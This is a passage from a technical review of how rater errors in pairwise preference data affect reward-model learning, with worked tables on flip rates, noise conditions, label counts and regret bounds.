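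Proposed methods get the missing information from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues prove that their flip-rate model converges if the true preference probabilities are known. Pan and colleagues add a small set of clean labels, which they suggest getting from expert audits or repeated annotation. The two sources can disagree, because an audit gives the expert's label, while repeated annotation gives something closer to the majority's.

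According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of opinions among raters who differ, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

### Swapping the responses

Comparisons have a symmetry that ordinary classification problems lack, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. If (a, b) denotes a comparison that shows a first and (b, a) denotes the same responses in the opposite order, then η(b, a) = 1 − η(a, b).

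If presentation order has no effect on raters, the swap also exchanges the two flip rates:

ρ₊(a, b) = ρ₋(b, a).

The two rates for a single comparison, ρ₊(a, b) and ρ₋(a, b), can still differ. They are equal only if the chance of error does not depend on which response is better, and raters who prefer longer responses err more often when the shorter one is better. In the earlier example with a short response a and a padded response b, raters flipped 60% of the labels that favoured a and 10% of those that favoured b.

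In that example, the clean posterior was 0.7 for the short response. If the dataset contains both orders equally often, raters flip 45% of the clean labels in each class, +1 and −1. A developer who compared only these average rates would not detect the raters' preference for longer responses.

Xu and colleagues' flip-rate model cannot represent this bias either. Its features ignore the order of the responses, so it can learn that raters err more when the lengths differ, but not that they err towards the longer response. In the example, a single flip rate for both labels would have to be 97.5% to turn the clean posterior of 0.7 into the noisy posterior of 0.31, although raters flip only 45% of the labels.

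Random ordering does help with a simpler bias. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, study noise with an unknown but constant flip rate for each class. They prove that noisy data determine the Bayes-optimal classifier only if there are two classes and both are equally common. Randomly ordered comparisons meet this requirement because the better response is equally likely to come first or second.

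The hurried rater errs 5% of the time when the first response is better and 20% of the time when the second is. At an exact tie, the noisy posterior is (1 − 0.05 + 0.2)/2 = 0.575. The share of +1 labels in the whole dataset is also 0.575, so the developer can use that share as the correct cutoff without knowing either flip rate.

The same method fails when the bias is a preference for longer responses, because the flip rates then vary between comparisons. In the example with the padded response, the overall share of +1 labels is 0.5, but the correct cutoff is 0.25 when the short response comes first and 0.75 when it comes second.

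### Prompts that leave out the context

Raters sometimes disagree because the prompt does not contain enough information to determine which response is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the question "Why is the sky blue?" as an example in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One response gives a scientific explanation, and the other suits a five-year-old. If 60% of raters imagine an adult asking, 40% imagine a child, and everyone picks the right response for the person they imagine, the votes split 60:40 even though no rater has made an error.

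The flip rate becomes 40% if the developer later decides that the user was an adult, and 60% if the developer decides the user was a child. Neither figure measures how carefully the raters worked. Stating the user's age in the prompt would have removed the disagreement.

Pitis and colleagues borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They suspect that many, perhaps most, comparisons require non-basic judgements. To test whether models use context, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which a change of context reverses the preference between the same two responses. A reward model with seven billion parameters matched the intended label 51.0% of the time without the context and 86.7% with it, and a model fine-tuned on such examples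 reached 98.5%. Context may help less with ordinary comparisons, because GPT-4 Turbo generated these examples through a process that made them easy to judge once the context is known.

Hidden context can also make the correct label depend on how one combines preferences. Pitis and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry approach implicitly uses the Borda rule, which ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives. Ranking them by average reward can give a different result. Suppose 60% of users favour the first of two responses by a reward margin of 2, and the other 40% favour the second by a margin of 4. The first response wins 0.6σ(2) + 0.4σ(−4) ≈ 54% of comparisons, but its average margin is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours the second.

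### When disagreement is not error

Some recent work keeps annotators' disagreement in the training data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from several annotators' votes, so a 60:40 split becomes a label of 0.6 rather than the majority label of 1.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winning response can hide other valid answers. For example, when asked for the year of Malaysia's independence, one person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

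That percentage is weak evidence by itself. Participants accepted 65% of the responses overall, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. Two acceptable responses can also differ in quality. The participants' written reasons are better evidence because they show that some rejected alternatives rested on coherent local or practical considerations.

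But disagreement is not always informative. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general. Consistent raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each of them again will not reveal the problem, and the remedy is to clarify the instructions.

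A minority vote is therefore not an error if the rater would stand by it and was answering the question the developer meant to ask. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency for longer answers to look more helpful as a common source of error in preference data, but also notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. A rater who picks the longer answer because they want the detail is expressing a preference, while one who picks it because it looks thorough, and would change their mind after reading it closely, has made an error.

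For a request to move a meeting to 10 AM, or a question about who is president of South Africa, a developer can reasonably use an expert's label and count labels that differ from it as flips. A choice between practical help and empathy has no correct label unless the prompt shows what the user needs. Counting 40% of those votes as flips would lead a developer to correct the reward model for errors the annotators didn't make.

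## Checking the bound when raters err most on close comparisons

Raters who err most on close comparisons can still satisfy the bounded-noise condition. Their flip rate may rise towards one half as two responses get closer in quality, but the condition only requires that the two flip rates for each comparison sum to less than 1 and that the upper bound on each rate be below 1. Two rates just under one half meet both requirements. The Massart condition is harder to meet, and so is Theorem 1's requirement that the distilled examples cover every comparison that can occur.

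### Boundary-consistent noise

Menon and colleagues define a family of label noise, boundary-consistent noise, in which errors peak where the clean label is most in doubt. The definition gives every example x a score s(x) and lets the flip rates depend on that score alone:

ρ₊(x) = f₊(s(x)) and ρ₋(x) = f₋(s(x)).

For comparisons the natural score is the reward margin, taken as positive when the first response is better. The definition has three conditions:

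- (a) The score ranks examples in the same order as the clean posterior: if η(x) < η(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).
- (b) Neither flip rate falls as the score rises towards the point where η = 1/2, and neither rises beyond it.
- (c) The difference f₊ − f₋ never increases as the score increases.

Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, because people make more mistakes on intrinsically harder examples. Their reasoning equates "hard" with "close to the boundary", but a preference comparison can be hard without being close. For example, one long legal argument may be much better than another even if it takes an expert to tell.

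Menon and colleagues admit that condition (c) is opaque. It holds automatically when the two rates are equal. In a comparison, if raters ignore the order of the responses, swapping the responses reverses the sign of the margin and exchanges the two rates. The difference f₊ − f₋ is therefore zero at a tie and takes opposite values at opposite margins. It can be non-increasing only if ρ₊ is no larger than ρ₋ whenever the first response is better, so any imbalance in the errors has to favour the better response. The raters who liked padding violated the condition, because most of their errors went against the better, shorter response.

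### If the better response is always the correct label

Suppose first that the response with the higher true reward is always the correct choice. All the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model is then rater error, and the flip rate is σ(−|margin|). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the model for reward modelling on this assumption. Each response has a fixed true utility, and the randomness comes from the annotator's biases towards the two responses. The difference between these biases follows a standard logistic distribution.

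Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, add a parameter ω for how uncertain the raters are. They divide the margin by ω before applying σ, so a larger ω moves every choice probability closer to 1/2. The table gives the flip rate for standard raters (ω = 1) and for less certain ones (ω = 2).

| Reward margin | Flip rate, ω = 1 | Sum of the two rates, ω = 1 | Flip rate, ω = 2 |
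|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

(Only one of the two rates ever operates on a given comparison, because its clean label never varies. The sum assumes that the other rate is the same.)

The sum is below 1 at every margin except zero, so the bounded-noise condition holds for every comparison that is not an exact tie. At a tie the sum equals 1, but neither response is better, so there is no correct label to learn and a developer loses nothing by dropping the comparison.

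Curves other than the logistic can also pass the test. Sun and colleagues state a weaker assumption, that an annotator picks the better response with a probability between one half and 1 that rises with the difference in utility. They justify it with psychological research on how people judge similar options. The Bradley-Terry model and the Thurstone model, which uses a normal distribution in place of the logistic one, are both special cases. Any such curve passes the test if it rises above one half as soon as the margin exceeds zero. Raters who simply guess whenever the margin is below 0.3 fail the test, because both rates equal one half across that band and the labels there contain no information about which response is better.

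The Massart condition fails even without a blind spot. It requires a single constant c below one half that caps every flip rate, but the flip rate σ(−|margin|) exceeds c whenever |margin| is below log((1 − c)/c). A cap of 0.45 rules out margins below 0.20, and a cap of 0.49 those below 0.04. Any finite dataset without ties has some cap below one half, because it has a smallest margin. But as the dataset grows, it includes closer pairs and the cap approaches one half, so a theorem that assumes a fixed constant gives no guarantee in the limit.

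Im and Li prove a guarantee that comes near this limit for preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The guarantee holds for flip rates up to one half minus a gap that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. But it uses a single flip rate for the whole dataset, and Im and Li assume that examples with opposite preferences form two clusters whose centres are far enough apart. They make the same assumption when they convert margin-dependent errors into one equivalent rate, so the guarantee does not cover a dataset full of close comparisons.

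### Limiting how many comparisons are close

Other theorists drop the uniform cap and restrict how common close comparisons may be. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, consider how often the best response to a prompt beats an alternative. They assume that, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of prompts on which it wins with probability at most 1/2 + t is no more than

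c · t^(α/(1 − α)),

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the preferences are. With c = 1 and α = 1/2, the best response may win less than 55% of the time on at most 5% of prompts. With α = 2/3, the limit is 0.25% of prompts. Values of α near 0 impose almost nothing, and values near 1 come close to forbidding close comparisons altogether. If reward margins spread smoothly through zero without piling up there, the share of close cases is roughly proportional to t, which corresponds to α = 1/2. So an ordinary mix of easy and close comparisons can satisfy this assumption although it violates the Massart condition.

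*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) combines the two ideas for classification in general. It still requires the two flip rates to sum to less than 1 for every example, and it separately limits how many examples lie near the decision boundary.

*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) goes further and puts no limit on the noise near the boundary. Away from the boundary, the flip rate only has to stay below a ceiling that falls with distance. The paper calls boundary-consistent noise much more restrictive, since it requires the flip rate itself to fall steadily. For preference data, the advantage of the looser condition is that it allows raters' errors on close comparisons to follow no pattern. It still requires raters to be reliable when one response is clearly better, which is doubtful for comparisons that are hard to judge.

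### If mistakes come on top of genuine disagreement

Now suppose that careful raters would still disagree, so that the Bradley-Terry probability is the clean posterior η, and that mistakes come afterwards. If both labels have the same flip rate f(x), the term that moves votes towards one response vanishes from the formula for the noisy posterior, which leaves

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(η − 1/2).

This is the symmetric-noise identity, which Menon and colleagues prove for any flip rate that varies with the example but not with its label. Errors multiply the clean preference by 1 − 2f. When f is below one half, this factor is positive, so the more common recorded label is the Bayes-optimal one.

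One half is the only cutoff that stays the same for clean and noisy labels. A developer who wants to keep only comparisons on which at least 70% of error-free labels agree cannot apply the same figure to the recorded votes, because a clean posterior of 0.70 becomes a noisy posterior of 0.58 with a flip rate of 0.3 and 0.66 with a flip rate of 0.1.

For a worked case, let the flip rate be 0.45 at a tie and fall off exponentially with the margin:

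f = 0.45 · exp(−|margin|).

| Reward margin | Flip rate f | 1 − 2f | Clean posterior η | Noisy posterior η̃ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.263 | 0.550 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.454 | 0.622 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.834 |

The two flip rates sum to at most 0.9, so the bounded-noise condition holds everywhere, including at ties. The cap of 0.45 also satisfies the Massart condition's limit on flip rates. But the Massart condition also requires that the two classes not overlap, and here they do, because a Bradley-Terry posterior always gives both labels some probability.

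Errors weaken the preference shown in the votes most where it was already weak. At a margin of 2, the votes retain 88% of the clean preference's distance from one half. At a margin of 0.2, they retain 26%, so a 55:45 split becomes 51:49. Whether the condition holds is a separate question from how much extra data is needed to learn from such votes.

The numbers also depend on counting each source of randomness once. If the better response is always the correct label, flips at the rate σ(−|margin|) already account for all of the randomness. A developer who adds these flips but also treats the Bradley-Terry probability as the clean posterior shrinks the preference toward 1/2 twice, and the noisy posterior at a margin of 0.2 drops to 0.505. The bounded-noise condition still holds except at ties, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

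### Which comparisons the collection rule keeps

Cheng and colleagues' rule collects a comparison only if its noisy posterior, η̃, lies beyond a cutoff set by the caps. With both caps at 0.45, η̃ must be below 0.275 or above 0.725. In the table above, only the comparison with a margin of 2 qualifies. The noisy posterior reaches 0.725 at a margin of about 1.35, so the rule excludes all closer comparisons.

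That can be most of a dataset. If the true rewards of the two responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the margin exceeds 1.35 in only about 34% of comparisons. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure is about 63%. If the better response always counts as the correct label, the flip rate comes arbitrarily close to 0.5, so the cap has to be 0.5 and the rule collects only comparisons with margins above about 1.1.

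A developer who knew more about the raters could keep more comparisons. Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 2 allows upper bounds that differ from one example to the next, and the two dataset-wide caps are only the simplest choice. If the developer somehow knew f for each comparison and used it as the bound, the rule would collect comparisons with margins above about 0.76, or 59% of them when the standard deviation is 1. It would still leave out comparisons closer to a tie.

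The bounded-noise condition holds, but the collected examples do not have the same support as the full data, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them alone. The method then relies on experts to label some of the close comparisons, where experts, too, are most likely to disagree.

If the two flip rates are equal, the recorded majority is correct on every comparison that is not a tie, so a developer can train on all the recorded labels as usual, without caps, cutoffs or expert labels. But equal rates are a strong assumption. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* shows that if the rates may depend on both the example and its label, and nothing else restricts them, the worst-case error of any method that uses only noisy data has a floor proportional to the average noise rate, however large the dataset.

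Cheng and colleagues' method works even when raters err more often in one direction than the other, but it requires known caps on the error rates and trustworthy labels for close comparisons. Ordinary training can do without both, provided that errors do not systematically favour the worse response.

### When the order of the noisy posteriors can be trusted

Boundary-consistent noise preserves more than the majority label. Proposition 7 of Menon and colleagues states that, if conditions (a) to (c) hold and the two rates always sum to less than 1, then

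η(x) < η(x′) implies η̃(x) < η̃(x′).

The recorded votes therefore rank comparisons in the same order as error-free votes would. With equal rates, this follows from the symmetric-noise identity, because as the margin grows, η moves away from one half and f falls, so both factors in (1 − 2f)(η − 1/2) grow in size. The noisy posteriors in the table above are all too small, but they are in the right order.

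Menon and colleagues use this property to learn without knowing the flip rates. They apply the Isotron, Kalai and Sastry's 2009 algorithm, to the noisy labels. It alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a non-decreasing curve that turns the score into a probability. In one test, Menon and colleagues assigned deterministic labels to 5,000 points in a plane, then flipped each label with probability 1/(1 + e^|s|). Raters who follow Bradley-Terry err at the same rate when the better response is always correct. This works out to about one flipped label in six. The classifier was right on 99.46% of clean test points.

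Menon and colleagues also tried the method on handwritten digits. It distinguished zeros from nines 97.0% of the time when 12% of the labels were flipped, and 64.7% of the time when 44% were flipped. The noise met the conditions in both cases, so meeting them does not by itself make a dataset good enough to train on. The digits were easier than preference data in one respect, because they first discarded every image close to the boundary between the two classes.

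The order can break when errors depend on more than closeness. Suppose one comparison is between two long legal memos, with a reward margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.40 because the memos are hard to check. Another is between two short emails, with a margin of 0.5 and a flip rate of 0.05.

| Comparison | Clean posterior η | Flip rate f | Noisy posterior η̃ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal memos | 0.731 | 0.40 | 0.546 |
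| Emails | 0.622 | 0.05 | 0.610 |

Error-free raters would agree more about the memos than the emails, but the recorded votes show more agreement about the emails. Condition (b) fails. Condition (a) gives the memos the higher score because their clean posterior is higher, and (b) then requires their flip rate to be no higher than that of the emails, but it is higher. Any score that satisfies (a) leads to the same contradiction. Both majorities are still correct, and the flip rates sum to 0.8 for the memos and 0.1 for the emails, so the bounded-noise condition holds for both comparisons.

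The flip-rate model that Xu and colleagues fit to preference data allows for this kind of failure. Its inputs include the reward margin, the lengths of the responses, and their perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. They include perplexity on the grounds that people find high-perplexity text harder to understand. The fitted noise would be boundary-consistent only if the flip rate depended on the reward margin alone and fell as the margin grew.

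Unequal rates can also break the order, even if both depend only on the margin. Menon and colleagues construct a case in which conditions (a) and (b) hold but (c) does not. Raters never flip a label that favours the first response, and they flip labels that favour the second at a constant rate, but only when the second is at least as good. If that rate is 0.4, the first response gets 67% of the votes on a comparison with a clean posterior of 0.45, but only 55% on one with a clean posterior of 0.55. The rates sum to at most 0.4, well within the bound, yet the majority is wrong on the 0.45 comparison.

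## How much errors on close comparisons slow learning

Cheng and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds only as the dataset grows without limit, and it allows both flip rates on a close comparison to be 0.49. Raters who err that often do little better than a coin toss, so a developer could need far more labels than anyone can afford. The number of extra labels depends on how close the flip rates are to one half and how many comparisons they affect.

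### From recorded labels to clean ones

A classifier's regret is its error rate minus that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. The noisy regret counts errors against recorded labels, and the clean regret counts them against clean ones. When both labels of a comparison have the same flip rate f, Menon and colleagues prove that

clean regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2ρmax),

where ρmax is the highest flip rate on any comparison. Noisy regret counts 10 times over if ρmax is 0.45 and 50 times over if it is 0.49. At one half the bound is infinite.

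The factor comes from how much a wrong ordering raises the expected error rate. On clean labels, predicting the less probable label for a comparison raises that rate by |2η − 1|. At a reward margin of 0.2, the right prediction disagrees with 45% of clean labels and the wrong one with 55%, a difference of 0.10. On recorded labels, the same mistake raises the error rate by only (1 − 2f)|2η − 1|, which is 0.026 with the flip rate from the earlier worked case, 0.45 · exp(−|margin|). Dividing by 1 − 2f recovers the clean difference, and the bound applies the largest such correction to every comparison.

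This is pessimistic, because few comparisons are that noisy. In the worked case the weight 1/(1 − 2f) is 10 at an exact tie but only 1.5 at a margin of 1. If the two rewards are independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 1, the average weight is about 2.1. Menon and colleagues give another bound that uses this average. For error rates, and for any a between 0 and 1, it is

clean regret ≤ (noisy regret / (1 − 2ρmax))^(1−a) · (average weight)^a.

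The average-weight bound depends less on ρmax than the worst-case bound does, but possibly more on the noisy regret. It is a weighted geometric mean of the worst-case bound and the average weight, which is at least 1, so it can beat the worst-case bound only when both bounds are above 1, where neither is informative. With a noisy regret of 0.001 and a ρmax of 0.45, the worst-case bound is 0.01 and the average-weight bound, at a = 1/2, is 0.15. The general version of the average-weight bound has an extra factor that helps if the classifier errs only where the recorded votes are nearly even.

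Bounds made for preference learning can have the same weakness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the pair with the worst margin dominates its uniform bound, and argues that the training loss should therefore give more weight to pairs that differ enough in meaning to warrant a strong ranking.

### Counting labels for one comparison

Suppose that many raters label the same comparison independently and the majority decides. Let p be the probability that one label favours the better response. By the normal approximation, the majority is right 95% of the time once the number of labels reaches about

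n = 2.7 · p(1 − p)/(p − 1/2)².

(The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the point below which 95% of a standard normal distribution lies.) For clean labels p is the clean posterior, and for recorded labels it is the noisy posterior. With the same flip rates as before, the counts are:

| Reward margin | Flip rate | Clean labels needed | Recorded labels needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.428 | 4,300 | 210,000 |
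| 0.2 | 0.368 | 270 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 42 | 220 |
| 1 | 0.166 | 10 | 26 |

Close comparisons require many labels even when annotators make no mistakes. At a margin of 0.2, a clean label differs from the Bayes-optimal label 45% of the time, so one label is very weak evidence of which response is better.

Errors then multiply the cost. Near a tie, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 for clean and recorded labels alike, so the count depends almost entirely on the distance from one half. Errors shrink that distance by a factor of 1 − 2f, which raises the count by a factor of

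1/(1 − 2f)².

At a margin of 0.2, where the flip rate is 0.368, the factor is about 14, which means one clean label is worth about 14 recorded ones. A developer would therefore save money by paying an expert ten times a rater's fee for a clean label. At a margin of 1, a clean label replaces only two or three recorded ones, so paying that much would waste money. The factor rises towards 100 as the margin approaches zero.

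*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward difference multiplied by the rater's attention β, plus a default tendency. Under this model, telling a reward difference of +δ from −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, whatever the procedure. With no default tendency, full attention (β = 1) to a difference of 0.2 produces the same votes as slight attention (β = 0.2) to a difference of 1. Both comparisons need about 270 labels, but a mistake on the second, which is hard to judge, loses five times as much reward. Choosing which comparisons to label does not help if attention to them stays the same, so Xing argues that better oversight has to raise attention to the comparisons that matter.

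A reward model pools information from many similar comparisons, most of them labelled once, rather than relying on 3,900 votes on one pair of responses. The total number of labels needed therefore depends on how noise is spread over the whole dataset.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure the noise on each comparison by its relative signal strength,

M(x) = max{(η̃(x) − 1/2)/(η(x) − 1/2), 0}.

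M is 1 when the recorded votes favour the better response as strongly as clean votes would, and 0 when they are evenly split or favour the wrong response. If both flip rates equal f, M is 1 − 2f.

Their oracle inequality holds for any classifier and any threshold κ above zero:

clean regret ≤ (share of comparisons with M ≤ κ) + noisy regret/κ.

On comparisons with strength above κ, a wrong ordering adds at most 1/κ times as much error on clean labels as on recorded ones. Every other comparison is counted as a full error, which is the worst case. The inequality holds for every κ, so one can choose the κ that gives the smallest total.

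This gives a finite answer where Menon and colleagues' factor is infinite. If the better response is always the correct label and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the flip rate reaches one half at a tie, and M is about half the margin when the margin is small. Suppose again that rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation 1, and that training has reduced the noisy regret to 0.001.

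| Threshold κ | Share with M ≤ κ | Noisy regret/κ | Bound on clean regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.010 | 0.123 |

The best threshold is near 0.03, so a classifier within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible on recorded labels is within 6.7 points on clean ones. This guarantee is weak, and halving the 6.7-point bound requires a noisy regret four times smaller.

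### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Suppose that all but a share ε of comparisons have a relative signal strength above κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on n recorded labels can guarantee an expected clean regret below

ε/2 + C/(κ√n),

where C is a constant. For any such method, some problem that fits the description makes it do at least this badly. They then consider the simplest method available, which ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded labels. Its expected clean regret is at most

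ε + (1/κ) · √(V/n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where V measures the complexity of the set of classifiers it chooses from. The two expressions have the same form. The factor of two in ε arises because the lower bound allows the method to know which comparisons are the weak ones, so that it can guess at random there and be right half the time.

So more elaborate methods can gain little in the worst case unless they have information beyond the recorded labels. In these formulas, as with a single comparison, halving κ quadruples the number of labels needed to reach the same regret.

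Relative signal strength, M, often has no positive minimum, as in the Bradley-Terry case above. Zhu and colleagues handle this by assuming that the share of comparisons with M ≤ κ is at most ε plus a multiple of κ^a. Their bound on regret then falls toward ε at a rate of n^(−a/(2+2a)), where n is the number of training comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry case, a is 1 and the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed regret takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times if M has a positive minimum.

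The result assumes an idealised learner, for which training finds the classifier with the fewest errors and the set of candidates includes the best classifier for the noisy labels but is too small to fit individual mistakes. Large networks do fit individual mistakes, and in Zhu and colleagues' image experiments, a network trained end to end lost accuracy as the noise grew. A linear classifier on features from a model pretrained without labels lost very little, and reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled 40% of the training images. Reward models are closer to the network trained end to end, because developers usually make them by fine-tuning a whole language model.

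Knowing the flip rates removes bias but does not restore the lost signal. Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, assume one flip rate per example, the same for both labels, and correct the loss so that minimising it on noisy labels amounts to minimising the clean risk. They tested this on images, audio and tables. The usual correction of this kind replaces the loss ℓ on a recorded label ỹ with

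((1 − f) · ℓ(ỹ) − f · ℓ(−ỹ))/(1 − 2f).

At a margin of 0.2 in the worked case, the recorded label gets a weight of 2.4 and its opposite a weight of −1.4. These weights make the average correct, but individual labels now affect the model much more strongly, and averaging out the fluctuations still takes roughly 14 times as many labels.

The result is worse when no assumption relates the two flip rates. The error floor in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* is then ρ/16. The abstract describes this floor as proportional to the average noise rate, but in the theorem ρ caps the sum of the two flip rates for every example, so a low average does not by itself guarantee a low floor.

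The proof uses two situations that produce the same distribution of recorded labels. With ρ = 0.4, 62.5% of clean labels favour the first response in one situation and the second response in the other, and raters flip a fifth of those majority labels. The recorded votes split 50:50 in both situations, and the floor is 2.5 percentage points however much data there is. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the comparison has a relative signal strength of zero and belongs to the share ε. The construction is impossible if raters flip labels at the same rate in both directions. In both papers, plain training is about as good as any other method without further assumptions, but the papers differ in how much damage the noise can do.

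### What a wrong ordering costs

One objection to all these counts is that close comparisons matter less. The oracle inequality counts every comparison with a weak signal as a full error, but a wrong ordering raises the expected error on that comparison by only |2η − 1|, which is small near a tie.

How far this reply goes depends on how the correct label is defined. With independent normal rewards as before, about 11% of comparisons have a margin below 0.2. If a reward model gets all of them wrong, its error rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry probability is the clean posterior. If the correct label is instead always the better response, |2η − 1| is 1 on every comparison and the error rate rises by the full 11 points. The model loses the same small amount of reward under either definition, so a developer who treats the better response as always correct should not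 judge the damage by error rates alone.

The reply fails for comparisons that are hard to judge even though they are not close. The two legal memos from the earlier example had a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.40. A majority vote on that pair needs about 310 recorded labels, compared with 10 clean ones, and ordering the memos wrongly adds 0.46 to the expected error on the pair.

Work on reward optimisation supports the reply where noise does follow the margin. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much true reward a language model can gain from M comparisons when its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model may not exceed K. The achievable gain grows roughly as

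√(min{log M, K}).

The growth is provably the same for noise-free and Bradley-Terry labels. Noise changes only a constant, which depends on the noise scale relative to the spread of rewards.

Their proof shows why by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair once and scoring each response by the share of comparisons it wins. As the number of responses grows, the expected gap in reward between the top scorer and the best response shrinks to zero, since the mistakes that remain are among responses of nearly equal reward. With 20,000 comparisons, this design compares each of 200 responses 199 times. In their experiments, by contrast, each sampled response went into only one pair. A formula of this shape still fitted well with noisy labels, although a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels instead of people. The theorem does not establish how small the constant becomes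 when the noise is heavy. Because the gain grows only with the square root of a logarithm, making up for a small constant takes many more comparisons.

### When close comparisons are common

Luo and colleagues also count reward instead of errors. Their regret is the average true reward lost when one picks the response that the trained reward model scores highest instead of the one that is truly best. Let E be the average squared error of the trained scores. Without any assumption about close comparisons, they prove that regret is at most a constant times E^(1/3). Under their margin condition, which limits the share of prompts on which the best response barely beats an alternative, the bound becomes

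regret ≤ constant × E^(1/(3 − 2α)).

As before, a larger α means clearer preferences.

A short calculation gives the same exponents. With two responses per prompt, we can split the prompts at a reward margin of t. A wrong choice on a prompt with a margin below t loses at most t. On the other prompts, a wrong choice requires an error of at least t in the score difference, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of prompts with so large an error to order E/t². The bound on the total loss is about t + E/t², which is smallest when t is near E^(1/3). The margin condition limits the share of prompts below t to a multiple of t^(α/(1 − α)), so the bound on the loss there falls from t to about t^(1/(1 − α)). Balancing this against E/t² gives a total bound of order E^(1/(3 − 2α)).

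Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without the condition and about 0.03 with it at α = 1/2, the value for margins that spread smoothly through zero. The bound approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. Where close comparisons are common, α is near 0 and the exponent is close to 1/3, its value without the condition.

The effect on data requirements is more dramatic, because squared error itself falls slowly. For a deep network, Luo and colleagues' regret bound shrinks roughly as

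N^(−b/((d + 2b)(3 − 2α))),

where N is the number of comparisons, d the dimension of the input and b the smoothness of the true reward. Take d = 10 and b = 2. Halving the bound takes about two million times as much data without the margin condition, 16,000 times with α = 1/2, and 128 times as α approaches 1. These are multipliers on a worst-case guarantee, and real reward models improve much faster than that. What carries over is the direction: the same score error does more harm when many prompts have close alternatives.

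*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) applies the same Chebyshev step to the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly. For any k, that share is at least the share of pairs with a margin of k or more, minus a term that shrinks with more data but grows as 1/k². A smaller k includes closer pairs in the bound, but halving k quadruples the subtracted term.

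Luo and colleagues' experiment on ambiguous labels supports their condition less than it seems to. They simulated 16,384 training comparisons and replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training and evaluation samples with random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. As that share grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run. But the true rewards did not change, so many of the altered comparisons still had a large reward margin and received uninformative votes. The experiment therefore shows how hard-to-judge comparisons affect a reward model. Comparisons with truly close rewards would put less reward at risk. Luo and colleagues suggest that filtering out ambiguous samples may be necessary, but a filter based on votes alone would discard hard-to-judge comparisons with large margins along with the close ones.

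### Guarantees for preference optimisation

The guarantee that Im and Li prove for preference optimisation covers a family of losses that includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the logistic loss. It applies after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, where other theories assume training to convergence. If the flip rate ε stays far enough below one half, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most a constant times

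exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of features and γ measures how tightly examples with the same preference cluster together. With 4,096 features, as in the Llama models they use, the exponent is about −273 at γ = 1 and −3.9 at γ = 0.1. Tight clusters make errors vanishingly rare, while loose ones leave an error rate of a few per cent even if the constant is 1.

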